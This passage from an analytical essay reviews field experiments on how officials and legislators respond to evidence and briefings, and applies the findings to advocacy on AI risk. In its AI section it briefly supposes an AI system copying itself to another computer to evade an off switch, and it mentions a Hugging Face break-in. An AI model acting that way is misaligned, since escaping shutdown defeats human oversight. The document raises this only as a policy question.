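A city that has tested a policy on its own residents already has information about it. If ignorance were the main obstacle to adoption, such cities would usually adopt whatever worked. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British group that applies behavioural science to public services. A typical trial tested whether a simpler letter got more people to pay an overdue fine. City staff helped design each trial and dealt with legal and political objections before it started. Afterwards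 they received a short report and a presentation of the results.

The cities adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. Good results made little difference, as cities adopted 30% of the messages that produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had no effect or made things worse. When the trials were ranked by effect size, adoption was 38% in the top third and 17% in the bottom third, but chance could explain that difference.

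Whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial mattered much more. When it had, the city adopted the new version in 14 of 21 trials (67%), compared with six of 52 (12%) when the message was new. After adjusting for the strength of the evidence, the city, the policy area and several other factors, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated the gap at 60 percentage points, with a standard error of 15. The 118 people they had asked to predict the gap, mostly researchers, guessed 11 points on average.

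DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. To send something new, a city must first find the staff and time to send it, then decide what it will say. If the city already sends a letter every year, it only has to change the wording, which is easy. When cities failed to adopt a new message, they had always stopped sending anything at all. The gap was about as large for online messages, so printing costs do not explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so differences in how well cities are run do not explain it either.

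Evidence did seem to matter once a routine existed. In the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted the change 90% of the time when the improvement was statistically significant and 45% of the time when it was not. The sample is small, and cities were not randomly assigned to have an existing letter. A department may keep sending letters it considers important and treat a new one as a passing experiment. DellaVigna and colleagues think it more likely that staff were especially keen on new messages, because these took more effort to test. If so, comparing existing messages with new ones understates the importance of routine.

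These results are evidence against a simple deficit model, in which officials fail to act because they lack information. When city staff mentioned the results of an old trial, they remembered them correctly in 14 cases out of 15. Asked what would help them adopt successful messages, officials ranked priority from senior decision-makers first, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least useful. The results fit better with the view that officials have many sources of information and little attention to give them, because busy officials acted when it took little extra work.

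DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was much more persuasive in municipalities that already sent reminder letters and only had to improve them. The estimate was imprecise, however, and a different model fitted the data about as well.

### Briefings for state legislators

Unlike mayors and city departments, which can put a policy into effect themselves, most legislators can only take a position on it. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether policy research changes these positions in a southern US state legislature, which he does not name. He worked for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in military veterans. He told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that he held the study's meetings himself, in an interview published as *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

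The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, according to Zelizer's thesis, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). All 76 agreed to meet. Zelizer briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills, explaining what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. He left a one-page summary and said that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills. Because every legislator heard about some bills and not others, the comparison does not depend on who was willing to meet.

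Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others. Cosponsoring means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.4), or one extra cosponsor for every 20 times Zelizer explained a bill. He describes this as a 60% increase, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is.

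One of the bills contained a drafting error that drew powerful opponents, and its sponsor corrected the error only after the briefings. Legislators who had heard about the error were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill and 16 points less likely to cosponsor it, though the second difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that legislators were responding to the content of the briefings and not just doing the briefer a favour.

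The briefings mainly influenced legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer scored this inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average score, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, while among those with low scores it made little difference. The briefings therefore widened the gap between likely supporters and other legislators, which is close to what the advocacy coalition framework predicts. However, working relationships as well as agreement affect whose bills a legislator cosponsors.

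Group discussion among legislators may have the opposite effect. In another of Zelizer's experiments, it appeared to reduce the partisan divide in support for a bill. This fits Weible's view that opponents learn from each other more easily in a suitable forum.

Conditions in this legislature were unusually good for a briefer. Members were part-time and had few staff. None of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, so a briefing had little other information to compete with. Almost nobody wanted to be seen opposing veterans, and adding a name to a bill required little of a member. The trial supported the deficit model, but it was an easy test of it.

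### Colleagues and lobbyists

Most members of this legislature shared office suites, so Zelizer could measure whether a briefing affected legislators who had not received it. He combined the first experiment with a second from the following year. Being briefed on a bill raised a legislator's cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9). When only her officemate had been briefed, her cosponsorship rose by 3.5 points (standard error 1.6). When both had been briefed, it rose by 11.8 points (standard error 2.9), more than the sum of the two separate effects.

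On these figures, nearly four-fifths of a briefing's effect spread to an officemate. The margins of error are wide, so the true proportion could be much lower. Earlier experiments found little sign of such influence, including one that used the random assignment of offices in Congress. Members of this legislature chose their own offices and often shared with friends, which may explain the difference.

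The influence also depended on whether a bill reached a vote of the full chamber. An officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that did and by 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to ask a colleague's opinion only when they have to decide.

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, treats this as cue-taking, and the result is good evidence for the network account. But the experiment could not show what passed between officemates. One may have told the other to sign, which would be cue-taking in the strict sense, or handed over the one-page summary, which would be an ordinary transfer of information. The Niskanen interview also covers later work in which legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues and switched to other colleagues who became better informed. If that is right,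 cue-taking depends on somebody already having the information.

Zelizer's second experiment was designed to compare messengers. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that some legislators heard about veterans' bills from the caucus staffer and others from a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew many members. The advocate presented the same information in person, but his briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised support by about four points after the researchers adjusted for which bills he covered.

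Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In two of them, a lobbyist for a private college sent about 200 legislators a request to tweet their support for education funding, and attached a research summary for a random selection of them. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed half of a similar group. None of the experiments found an effect. Across the first two experiments, 2.4% of the legislators' responses were supportive with no research, 3.2% after one round of research and 1.2% after two. In the third, no legislator in either group tweeted support.

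The three email experiments are less informative than they look. Very few legislators tweeted, regardless of what they received, and lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when members are still drafting a bill. The comparison between the staffer and the advocate is more useful because both gave the same information. But only 29 legislators were assigned to the staffer and 24 to the advocate, and because there was only one person in each role, their personalities could explain the difference.

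If the difference is real, it supports the network account but also shows that knowing people was not enough, since the advocate was well connected. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trusted the staffer more because he was non-partisan and worked for the legislature. They also cite a study in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking a staff member out to dinner, but not by making the same case in the capitol building.

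### Matching researchers with members of Congress

Max Crowley and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tried to build working relationships between researchers and the US Congress. *Federal use of research evidence*, by Green, Crowley and Scott, describes their Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Its staff find out what evidence congressional offices need, prepare a network of researchers to respond quickly, and help the two sides keep working together. In a pilot, they matched researchers with ten offices, which led to 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis about children and young people.

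A randomised trial in Congress was under way in 2019, and Crowley and colleagues published the results in 2021. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the programme increased the use of research evidence in legislation. It also says that no one had previously proved by experiment that any such solution works, which overlooks Zelizer's results.

Greater "use" is harder to interpret here. In *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues describe a questionnaire they gave to 80 congressional staff and a method for coding the text of bills. A senator who adds a citation to a bill she would have introduced anyway would count as using more research, although this use may be purely symbolic. The programme also combined information with personal contact. Its success fits the network account, but it could equally have succeeded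 because the researchers answered questions the offices had asked.

Other researchers have applied the approach in state legislatures. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial on whether state legislators use research in public discourse. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that such evidence and data affected legislators' engagement differently depending on their party, which gives some support to the coalition account.

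More recent work in Texas has focused on the researchers. Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, adapted the congressional programme and recorded how much participating researchers knew about policy at the start. Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, evaluated the researchers' training. These studies are not evidence that legislators act differently as a result, though better-prepared researchers may well give better briefings.

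### What information alone can change

In the Brazilian trial, mayors already wanted more revenue, had good evidence that the letters would raise it, and could send them without asking a legislature. Hjort and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to policies that are expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. Results from the American cities suggest that the policy should also fit into something the organisation already does. Information alone probably changes policy most often when all of these conditions hold.

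Actions on frontier AI differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions:

| Action | Evidence that it would work | Whose agreement it needs | Existing routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending tax reminders in Brazil | Several randomised trials | The mayor's | Often |
| Cosponsoring a state veterans' bill | An explanation of the bill and its costs | The legislator's | Yes |
| Improving a safety test that a government institute already runs | Results from trying it on current models | The officials in charge | Yes |
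| Asking a minister about loss of control | Little needed, since the question commits nobody to a policy | The legislator's | Yes |
| Requiring an off switch in advanced models | Arguments and past incidents, but no trial of the law | Both chambers of Congress and usually the president | No |

The off-switch law is very different from a reminder letter. The mayors heard about a remedy and how well it had worked elsewhere, while briefings on AI risk mostly describe a problem. A legislator could accept everything Hinton says about loss of control and still not know whether an off switch would work against an AI system that had copied itself to another computer, or whether the law would drive companies abroad.

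Disagreement among experts should also weaken the effect. Hjort and colleagues use a standard model in which a rational person gives new evidence the weight

$$\pi = \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{V_{\text{own}} + V_{\text{evidence}}},$$

where each $V$ measures uncertainty, in her own view and in the evidence. A legislator who thinks that an expert's forecast is four times as uncertain as her own view should give it a weight of one-fifth. But the same formula offers briefers some hope. If she has hardly thought about AI and her own view is nine times as uncertain as the expert's, the weight rises to nine-tenths. A first briefing on a new subject could therefore change beliefs more than the Brazilian studies did, until another expert arrives and contradicts it.

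Changing beliefs is still not enough to pass a law. If 45 US senators supported an AI bill and a briefing converted 15% of the other 55, the same rate as among the Brazilian mayors, the bill would gain about eight votes and reach 53. That is a majority, but ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and sponsors who needed unanimous consent would still be far short of it. If the bill had started with 53 supporters, the same briefing would have brought it to 60. A modest effect can therefore decide the outcome only when a proposal is already close to passing.

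These trials may be a poor guide to how politicians respond to briefings on AI risk. Tax letters and veterans' bills are minor matters, and a politician who believes that AI might kill her constituents has a much stronger reason to act than one who hopes to collect a little more tax. But large stakes attract opponents as well as supporters, and the veterans' bills had almost no organised opposition.

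The trials are a better guide to smaller steps. Cosponsoring an AI bill, signing a statement or asking a question takes little effort and needs no one else's agreement, so Zelizer's effect of about five points is a sensible starting guess, though competing information could make it smaller. Most of the gain would probably come from members who were already sympathetic. Campaigners resemble the citizen advocate more than the caucus staffer, which is a reason to brief the legislature's own staff and let them pass the information on. For civil servants, the city trials suggest finding an existing test, form or reporting rule and proposing a better version.

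## How officials weigh evidence that conflicts with their views

Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials revised their beliefs about programmes for young children, but probably few of those officials had built a career on attacking or defending such programmes. AI regulation is more like privatisation or the minimum wage, where a legislator may have chosen a side before seeing any evidence. Experiments on those two subjects are a harder test of the deficit model's second premise, that policymakers accept what experts tell them.

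Psychologists who study motivated reasoning distinguish between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion and wanting to reach a particular one. Researchers can't observe a reader's goal directly, so they give the same numbers to people with opposite views and compare their mistakes. Participants have no donors or party leaders to please, unlike legislators voting on a bill, so these studies help to separate motivated reasoning from political self-interest.

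### Elected politicians in Denmark

In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, and 954 took part in the study. Danish councils decide whether private firms should run public services, and councillors disagree strongly about this. The councillors first stated their views on the issue, then saw invented counts of people satisfied and dissatisfied with either two schools or two road maintenance suppliers. In the school version, 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, but councillors had to calculate these percentages from the counts.

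Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled only A and B, and 73% to 77% of them identified the better one, regardless of their politics. Others saw similar figures with the suppliers labelled "public" and "private". The researchers estimated that councillors whose views best fitted the result were right 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 38% to 61% for those whose views conflicted with it most. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Danish citizens who took the same test showed a similar bias, so political experience did not seem to protect the councillors from it.

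The question was which supplier did better on the figures shown, so a councillor's wider knowledge of private schools had no bearing on the answer, even if it could reasonably limit how much one table changed her mind. She may instead have been in a hurry and gone by the label, which would be a shortcut rather than a defence of her beliefs. The result for a briefer is much the same whether she was hurrying or defending her beliefs.

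The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias. They showed councillors success rates at two rehabilitation centres for one, three or five kinds of injury. One centre did better in every comparison, by about 83% to 75%. When the private centre was better, the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most liked this result and those who most disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one comparison to 50 with five. When the public centre was better, the gap grew by about as much, but that increase could be due to chance.

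About 77% of councillors who liked the correct answer gave it when they saw one comparison, and 92% did when they saw five. The share hardly changed among those who disliked the answer, so the extra evidence did not help them, though it did not clearly make them less accurate. A campaigner who adds four more charts to a briefing on AI risk may mostly be giving her allies better arguments, which would be consistent with the advocacy coalition framework.

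Another possible remedy is to make people justify their answers, which reduces several kinds of bias in ordinary citizens. In a related experiment, 889 Danish councillors compared suppliers of care for the elderly. Some knew in advance that they would have to write an argument aimed at someone who disagreed with them. Without this requirement, councillors were right 92% of the time when the result suited them best and 57% when it suited them least. With it, the figures were 98% and 44%, so the gap widened from 35 points to 54. Among citizens the gap narrowed from 51 points to 34, but that change was not statistically significant at the usual level.

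In a separate experiment in 2016, the same requirement led councillors to spend 21% longer reading the figures, so laziness does not explain the extra bias. The bias came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, and those elected the year before showed no such effect. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them and to bring up other things, such as staff training, when they did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it makes sense if politicians learn on the job that voters punish them for changing their minds. Legislators face the same requirement in a public hearing on AI, which is one argument for briefing them in private first.

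### Civil servants at the World Bank and the UK aid department

Civil servants have a formal duty to be impartial, and voters do not expect them to stick to a party's position. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested whether they read evidence impartially. They surveyed 2,053 staff of the World Bank and 825 staff of the UK's Department for International Development, then the ministry responsible for foreign aid. Each participant had to interpret a table with these numbers:

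| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Group Y | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The staff did not see the last column. Someone who glances at the table will notice the 223 and wrongly conclude that group X did better. For one-fifth of the staff, the table described patients who had or had not used a new skin cream. For the rest, it described places that had or had not raised the minimum wage, and the outcome was whether the incomes of the poorest 40% rose or fell. Banuri and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half the staff in each condition, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

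Staff answered correctly 65% of the time about the skin cream and 45% of the time about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. The minimum wage question was also more complicated, so the drop could have causes other than bias. Better evidence of bias is that mistakes varied with people's political views. When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to answer correctly. When the figures showed that it helped the poor, those who most wanted larger income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly. Political views had no detectable effect on answers about the skin cream.

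These effects are much smaller than those among Danish councillors, but the difference does not prove that civil servants are less biased. The Danish researchers asked about the exact issue in dispute, while Banuri and colleagues asked a general question about inequality, which is a less reliable indicator of a person's views on the minimum wage.

In a second, non-political experiment, staff had to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Only 22% chose the gamble. When the wording was instead that 8,000 people would die under the first treatment, 65% chose the gamble. The two versions were not quite identical, since the first did not specify that everyone not saved would die. Even so, the result suggests that whoever words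 the options in a briefing has a good deal of influence over which one officials recommend.

### A worked example of updating

After reading a table correctly, an official must still decide how far to change her own view. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) measured how far 400 people changed theirs. They recruited them mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, defined as officials in government agencies and ministries, not elected politicians. The others were researchers and aid agency staff.

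Participants, including policymakers and researchers, estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They spread their estimate over a range of possible effects, which showed how sure they were. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and estimated again. The policymakers at first expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about such programmes.

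Suppose that an official expects an increase of 2 percentage points. Her uncertainty has a variance of 1.41, which means she is 95% sure that the true effect is between about −0.3 and 4.3 points. One study then finds an increase of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 7. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the study's variance is $(3/1.96)^2 = 2.34$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives the study a weight of

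$$\pi = \frac{1.41}{1.41 + 2.34} = 0.376,$$

and her new estimate should be

$$2 + 0.376 \times (4 - 2) = 2.75.$$

Real officials departed from this rule in two ways. The median policymaker in the experiment behaved as if a result were 0.52 points better than it was and as if its variance were 0.89 lower. If our official does the same, she treats the study as a finding of 4.52 with a variance of 1.45. Its weight rises to 0.493, and her new estimate is

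$$2 + 0.493 \times (4.52 - 2) = 3.24.$$

Now suppose the study had found no effect, with an equally wide interval. This would be bad news by the same amount, since the result would be 2 points below her estimate instead of 2 points above it.

| Study result | New estimate under Bayes' rule | New estimate with the observed biases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (good news) | 2.75 | 3.24 |
| 0 points (bad news) | 1.25 | 1.27 |

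She should move by 0.75 points in either case, but she moves by 1.24 points after good news and 0.73 after bad news. Her response to bad news is nearly correct only because she makes two errors that cancel out. She treats the result as less bad than it was and trusts it more than she should.

The example combines two medians, so it may not describe any particular official. Among policymakers alone, the evidence for optimism just missed the usual standard of significance, though it was stronger for the whole sample. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers, aid staff and researchers. The answers were also noisy, and only 55% implied a weight between zero and one, as Bayes' rule requires.

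The evidence that people neglect uncertainty is even weaker. A direct comparison of responses to wide and narrow confidence intervals gave a significant result in only one of three versions of the analysis. Lowering every study's variance by the same amount also does not work well for precise studies. If the interval in the example had run from 2 to 6, the adjustment would move the official's estimate to about 4.3, above the study's own estimate.

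People did respond to uncertainty when real money was involved. Participants divided funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wider intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments. Vivalt and Coville roughly calculate that they would have given 14.5 points less if they had understood how uncertain the results were.

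Policymakers can also accept bad news. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List report that policymakers who were too optimistic about a widely used programme adjusted their views after a large field experiment showed that it did not work. A warning about AI is different because it concerns a danger, not a disappointing programme. If officials are similarly optimistic about dangers, they will find reassurance easier to accept than warnings.

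### Remedies that researchers tried on civil servants

Asking Danish politicians for a justification made them more biased, but civil servants have responded better to discussion with colleagues. Banuri and colleagues gave their questions to 81 economists from the UK aid department at an annual retreat. The economists answered alone in the morning and again in the afternoon after discussing the questions in pairs. Accuracy on the table of numbers rose by 12%, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. According to a World Bank brief, discussion also removed sunk cost bias, the tendency to keep funding a project because of the money already spent on it.

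Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording in the disease question. Banuri and colleagues suspect this is because discussion helps most with "eureka" problems, where everyone recognises the right answer once somebody says it. The disease question has no such answer, since it asks people to choose between saving some lives for certain and taking a gamble.

Changing how officials see the evidence can also help. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support various hypothetical programmes. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports that 192 people from 22 agencies took part. The programme descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether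 it changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an earlier step.

These differences had surprisingly little influence. A programme with 10% more impact was worth only about 3.3% more to the employees. That rose to about 5.9% when they saw two similar programmes side by side, and to about 5.3% when they saw the annual cost per person affected, which they could have calculated themselves. Some of the insensitivity to impact may reflect real preferences, since an official can gain from launching a programme however many people it helps. But if preferences explained all of it, making the comparison easier should not have changed the answers. The side-by-side result is more convincing than the cost result, because employees may have taken the cost figure as a hint about what they were supposed to care about.

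Vivalt and Coville found that sample sizes may convey uncertainty better than confidence intervals do. In this experiment, online workers bid tokens for study results that could help them win a bonus. For the most precise result, someone following Bayes' rule would have bid about 40 tokens. The workers bid 22 when told the width of its confidence interval and 26 when told the sample size. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval from the same study, although the two contain the same information. Busy officials probably misunderstand intervals too, but this experiment included no officials.

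The most ambitious remedy was a course in causal inference, meaning methods for working out what causes what. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with a Pakistani academy that trains "deputy ministers", who are career officials chosen by competitive exam. They randomly assigned the officials either a book introducing causal inference or a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote graded essays and attended a workshop. The causal inference course raised the officials' rating of quantitative analysis by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*.

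Months later the officials had to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a real decision for some of them. They read a summary of a randomised trial on the long-term benefits of the worm treatment and chose again. Among those who had taken the statistics course, support for the treatment rose from 40% to 80%. The change came only from officials who had underestimated the benefits. Some of those who had read the self-help book moved away from the trial's result.

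The officials were probably not just trying to please the researchers, who had told them beforehand that computer skills were important. The course improved their reasoning, but it also taught them to prefer one kind of evidence. They were then willing to pay about half as much as before for studies that show only correlations.

### Forecasts without an answer key

Each of these tasks had a correct answer or a measured effect, but a forecast of AI catastrophe has neither yet. A legislator who hears that an expert puts the chance of human extinction at 10% has no sample size or confidence interval to help her decide how much weight to give the estimate.

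Two people can follow Bayes' rule and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two legislators both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% before they hear about the Hugging Face break-in. The first thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, so she should raise her estimate to about 3%. The second thinks it is equally likely in both worlds, so he should stay at 1%. No experiment has established which of them is right about the incident. Either or both may be engaging in motivated reasoning, but a briefer cannot tell from their answers.

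The remedies are also less promising for forecasts of human extinction. Two colleagues who discuss such a forecast are unlikely to suddenly see the right answer. Training like that in Pakistan might even lead officials to give the forecast less weight, because no randomised trial can test it.

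## An experiment with AI policy emails to US state legislators

In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists now at Purdue University, tested what makes legislators' offices more likely to open evidence about AI. Working with a non-partisan think tank on AI policy, they emailed about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States. The trial measured interest rather than votes, but unlike the trials on tax letters and veterans' bills, it was about AI.

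### Six versions of an email

The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The rest of the message varied at random (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some legislators received a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, or one about growing competition between the United States and China. Others received neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. A control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website.

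Schiff and Schiff made six versions of the email by combining each of these three messages with each of two frames. One frame emphasised economic and technological competition, and the other emphasised the ethics and social effects of AI. Schiff and Schiff registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results afterwards.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. The two frames did equally well. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that this was true regardless of party.

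These percentages are relative increases. The absolute effect depends on the share of control offices that engaged, which the paper's abstract and the article do not give. If the share was 2%, expert information would have raised it to about 2.6%, or roughly six more offices in every 1,000. If it was 20%, expert information would have raised it to 25.6%, or 56 more offices in every 1,000. Either result might satisfy a think tank, since changing the text of an email costs almost nothing, but in the 2% case very few more offices would engage.

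The difference between the 28% and 34% increases probably means little. If 10% of control offices engaged, for example, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for narratives. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone could produce a gap three times as large. The trial therefore gives briefers no good reason to prefer either approach. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that narratives did even as well as expert information, because people in AI policy value technical expertise so highly and have set up task forces and fellowships to supply it.

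The trial does not show that information was unimportant, because Williams's arrest is information too. A legislator who had never heard of it would learn that the police use such software and that it makes mistakes. Both kinds of message gave legislators information about AI, while the control email described a think tank. The comparison was not a very demanding test, since it shows only that offices were more curious about AI than about the organisation writing to them.

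### Which legislatures responded

Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year and have few staff, while others work all year and have many staff. Offices in the better-resourced legislatures engaged more with both stories and expert information. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff could randomise the emails but not the states' resources or experience, so other differences between the states may explain either pattern.

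If both patterns are real, they support different accounts of why legislators neglect AI. The deficit model would predict the greater interest in states that had not yet passed AI laws, because those legislators probably had more to learn. The effect of resources fits the view that attention is scarce. Schiff and Schiff describe a dilemma for briefers, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but were less likely to respond.

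Meeting legislators in person might help. The part-time legislators in Zelizer's study all agreed to a meeting. A legislator who doesn't read all her email may still have ten minutes for a visitor, though a think tank cannot visit 7,300 legislators.

### What a click shows

People click on a fact sheet before reading it, so a click is a sign that they wanted the information, not a measure of how it affected their views. Someone who clicked may have closed the page after a few seconds, or read it all and decided that AI needs no regulation. Attending a webinar takes more commitment, but the headline figures combine the offices that attended with those that only clicked.

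The person who clicked may also have been an aide rather than the legislator. An aide's click is still useful to a briefer, but it isn't evidence that the legislator learned anything. Aides probably made the largest share of clicks in the legislatures that engaged most, since those have the most staff to read email.

Neither frame concerned catastrophic risk. Legislators had argued about policing and competition with China for years, so both frames gave them a familiar way to think about AI. Loss of control was less familiar, and in 2021 a briefer telling a story about it would have had to invent most of it. By August 2026, a briefer could tell a true one, about the break-in at Hugging Face. The trial is weak evidence that this story would attract about as many clicks as a technical summary, because the subject and the public's interest in it had changed so much.

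### Economic evidence about child maltreatment

A similar trial earlier in 2021 suggests that an effect on attention can easily disappear at the next step. Purtle and colleagues emailed state legislators about child maltreatment and other harmful childhood experiences, which raise the risk of mental illness and addiction later in life. They sent two emails, two weeks apart, and the first reached 6,509 legislators. Legislators in one group of states received national figures on how common such experiences are, those in a second group received figures for their own state, and those in a third received state figures plus estimates of what maltreatment costs the state's public services.

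The cost estimates seemed to attract attention. In the third group, which received them, 22.8% of offices opened the first email, compared with 18.5% of those sent national figures and 14.9% of those sent only state figures. The whole increase over national figures came from Democrats, 28.4% of whom opened the email with costs, compared with 19.3% for the one with national figures. Among Republicans, the shares were 17.4% and 17.8%.

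In an earlier survey, Republican legislators told researchers that economic evidence was extremely important to them, and they rated it more highly than Democrats did. Yet mentioning economic impact in the subject line did not make Republican offices more curious about child maltreatment, so what legislators say they want from a briefing may be a poor guide to what they will open. Motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because these offices were responding to a subject line before seeing any evidence.

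The extra attention did not lead to more clicks on the policy brief. Only 3.2% of offices clicked through to it after the first email, and the share was about the same in all three groups. Sixteen legislators, or 0.3%, asked to consult the researcher.

| Step, first email | Legislators | Share of those reached |
|---|---|---|
| Email delivered | 6,509 | 100% |
| Email opened | 1,220 | 18.7% |
| Policy brief clicked | 208 | 3.2% |
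| Consultation requested | 16 | 0.3% |

These rates give a rough idea of scale for the AI trial. If about 3% of Schiff and Schiff's control offices engaged, a 28% increase would be less than one percentage point. The AI emails may have drawn much more engagement than that, since they offered a webinar and covered a newer subject.

Even the effect on opening is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues randomised whole states so that legislators in one group would not forward material to colleagues in another. Legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, so randomising 50 states provides much less information than randomising 6,509 individuals would. When Purtle and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect stayed about the same but was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the parties comes from the analysis without this adjustment.

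Party thus appeared to matter for child maltreatment but not for the framing of AI. One explanation is that Democrats were already more likely to sponsor and vote for bills on harmful childhood experiences, while neither party had made AI its own issue. But the two trials are hard to compare because one counted opened emails and the other counted clicks and webinar visits. Clicks are the outcome they share, and there economic evidence made no difference in either party, although Democrats clicked about twice as often as Republicans whichever email they received.

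Another experiment that Purtle and colleagues cite found that fictional stories about families increased Democratic legislators' support for childcare policies and reduced Republicans' support. A briefer's story could therefore get more people to click and still lose a bill votes, which Schiff and Schiff's trial would not have detected.

### What legislators thought about AI in 2021

After the AI trial, the same legislators received an invitation to an online survey. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report answers from 129 of them in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

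The parties largely agreed that AI was a problem. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said that such risks would not be too hard to address. Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

They disagreed more about remedies:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
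|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks of AI are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The last two rows show that the parties could also disagree about risk when AI touched on policing or defence, where they already had opposing views. The first row shows them agreeing, but the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the true gap could be 20 points or more.

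Respondents also ranked the groups that legislators should listen to about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions both parties ranked academics second on average out of seven groups. This is encouraging for researchers who give briefings, though legislators who answer a survey from academics probably like academics more than those who don't.

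### How the same technology divided the parties

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how sponsors define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into.

In Idaho, a Republican proposed to regulate software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Academic concern about bias had helped start the debate, and supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Some legislators replied that no such bias existed. The sponsor then emphasised transparency, and amendments removed a requirement that the software be free of bias. The legislature unanimously passed the amended bill, which focused on transparency instead.

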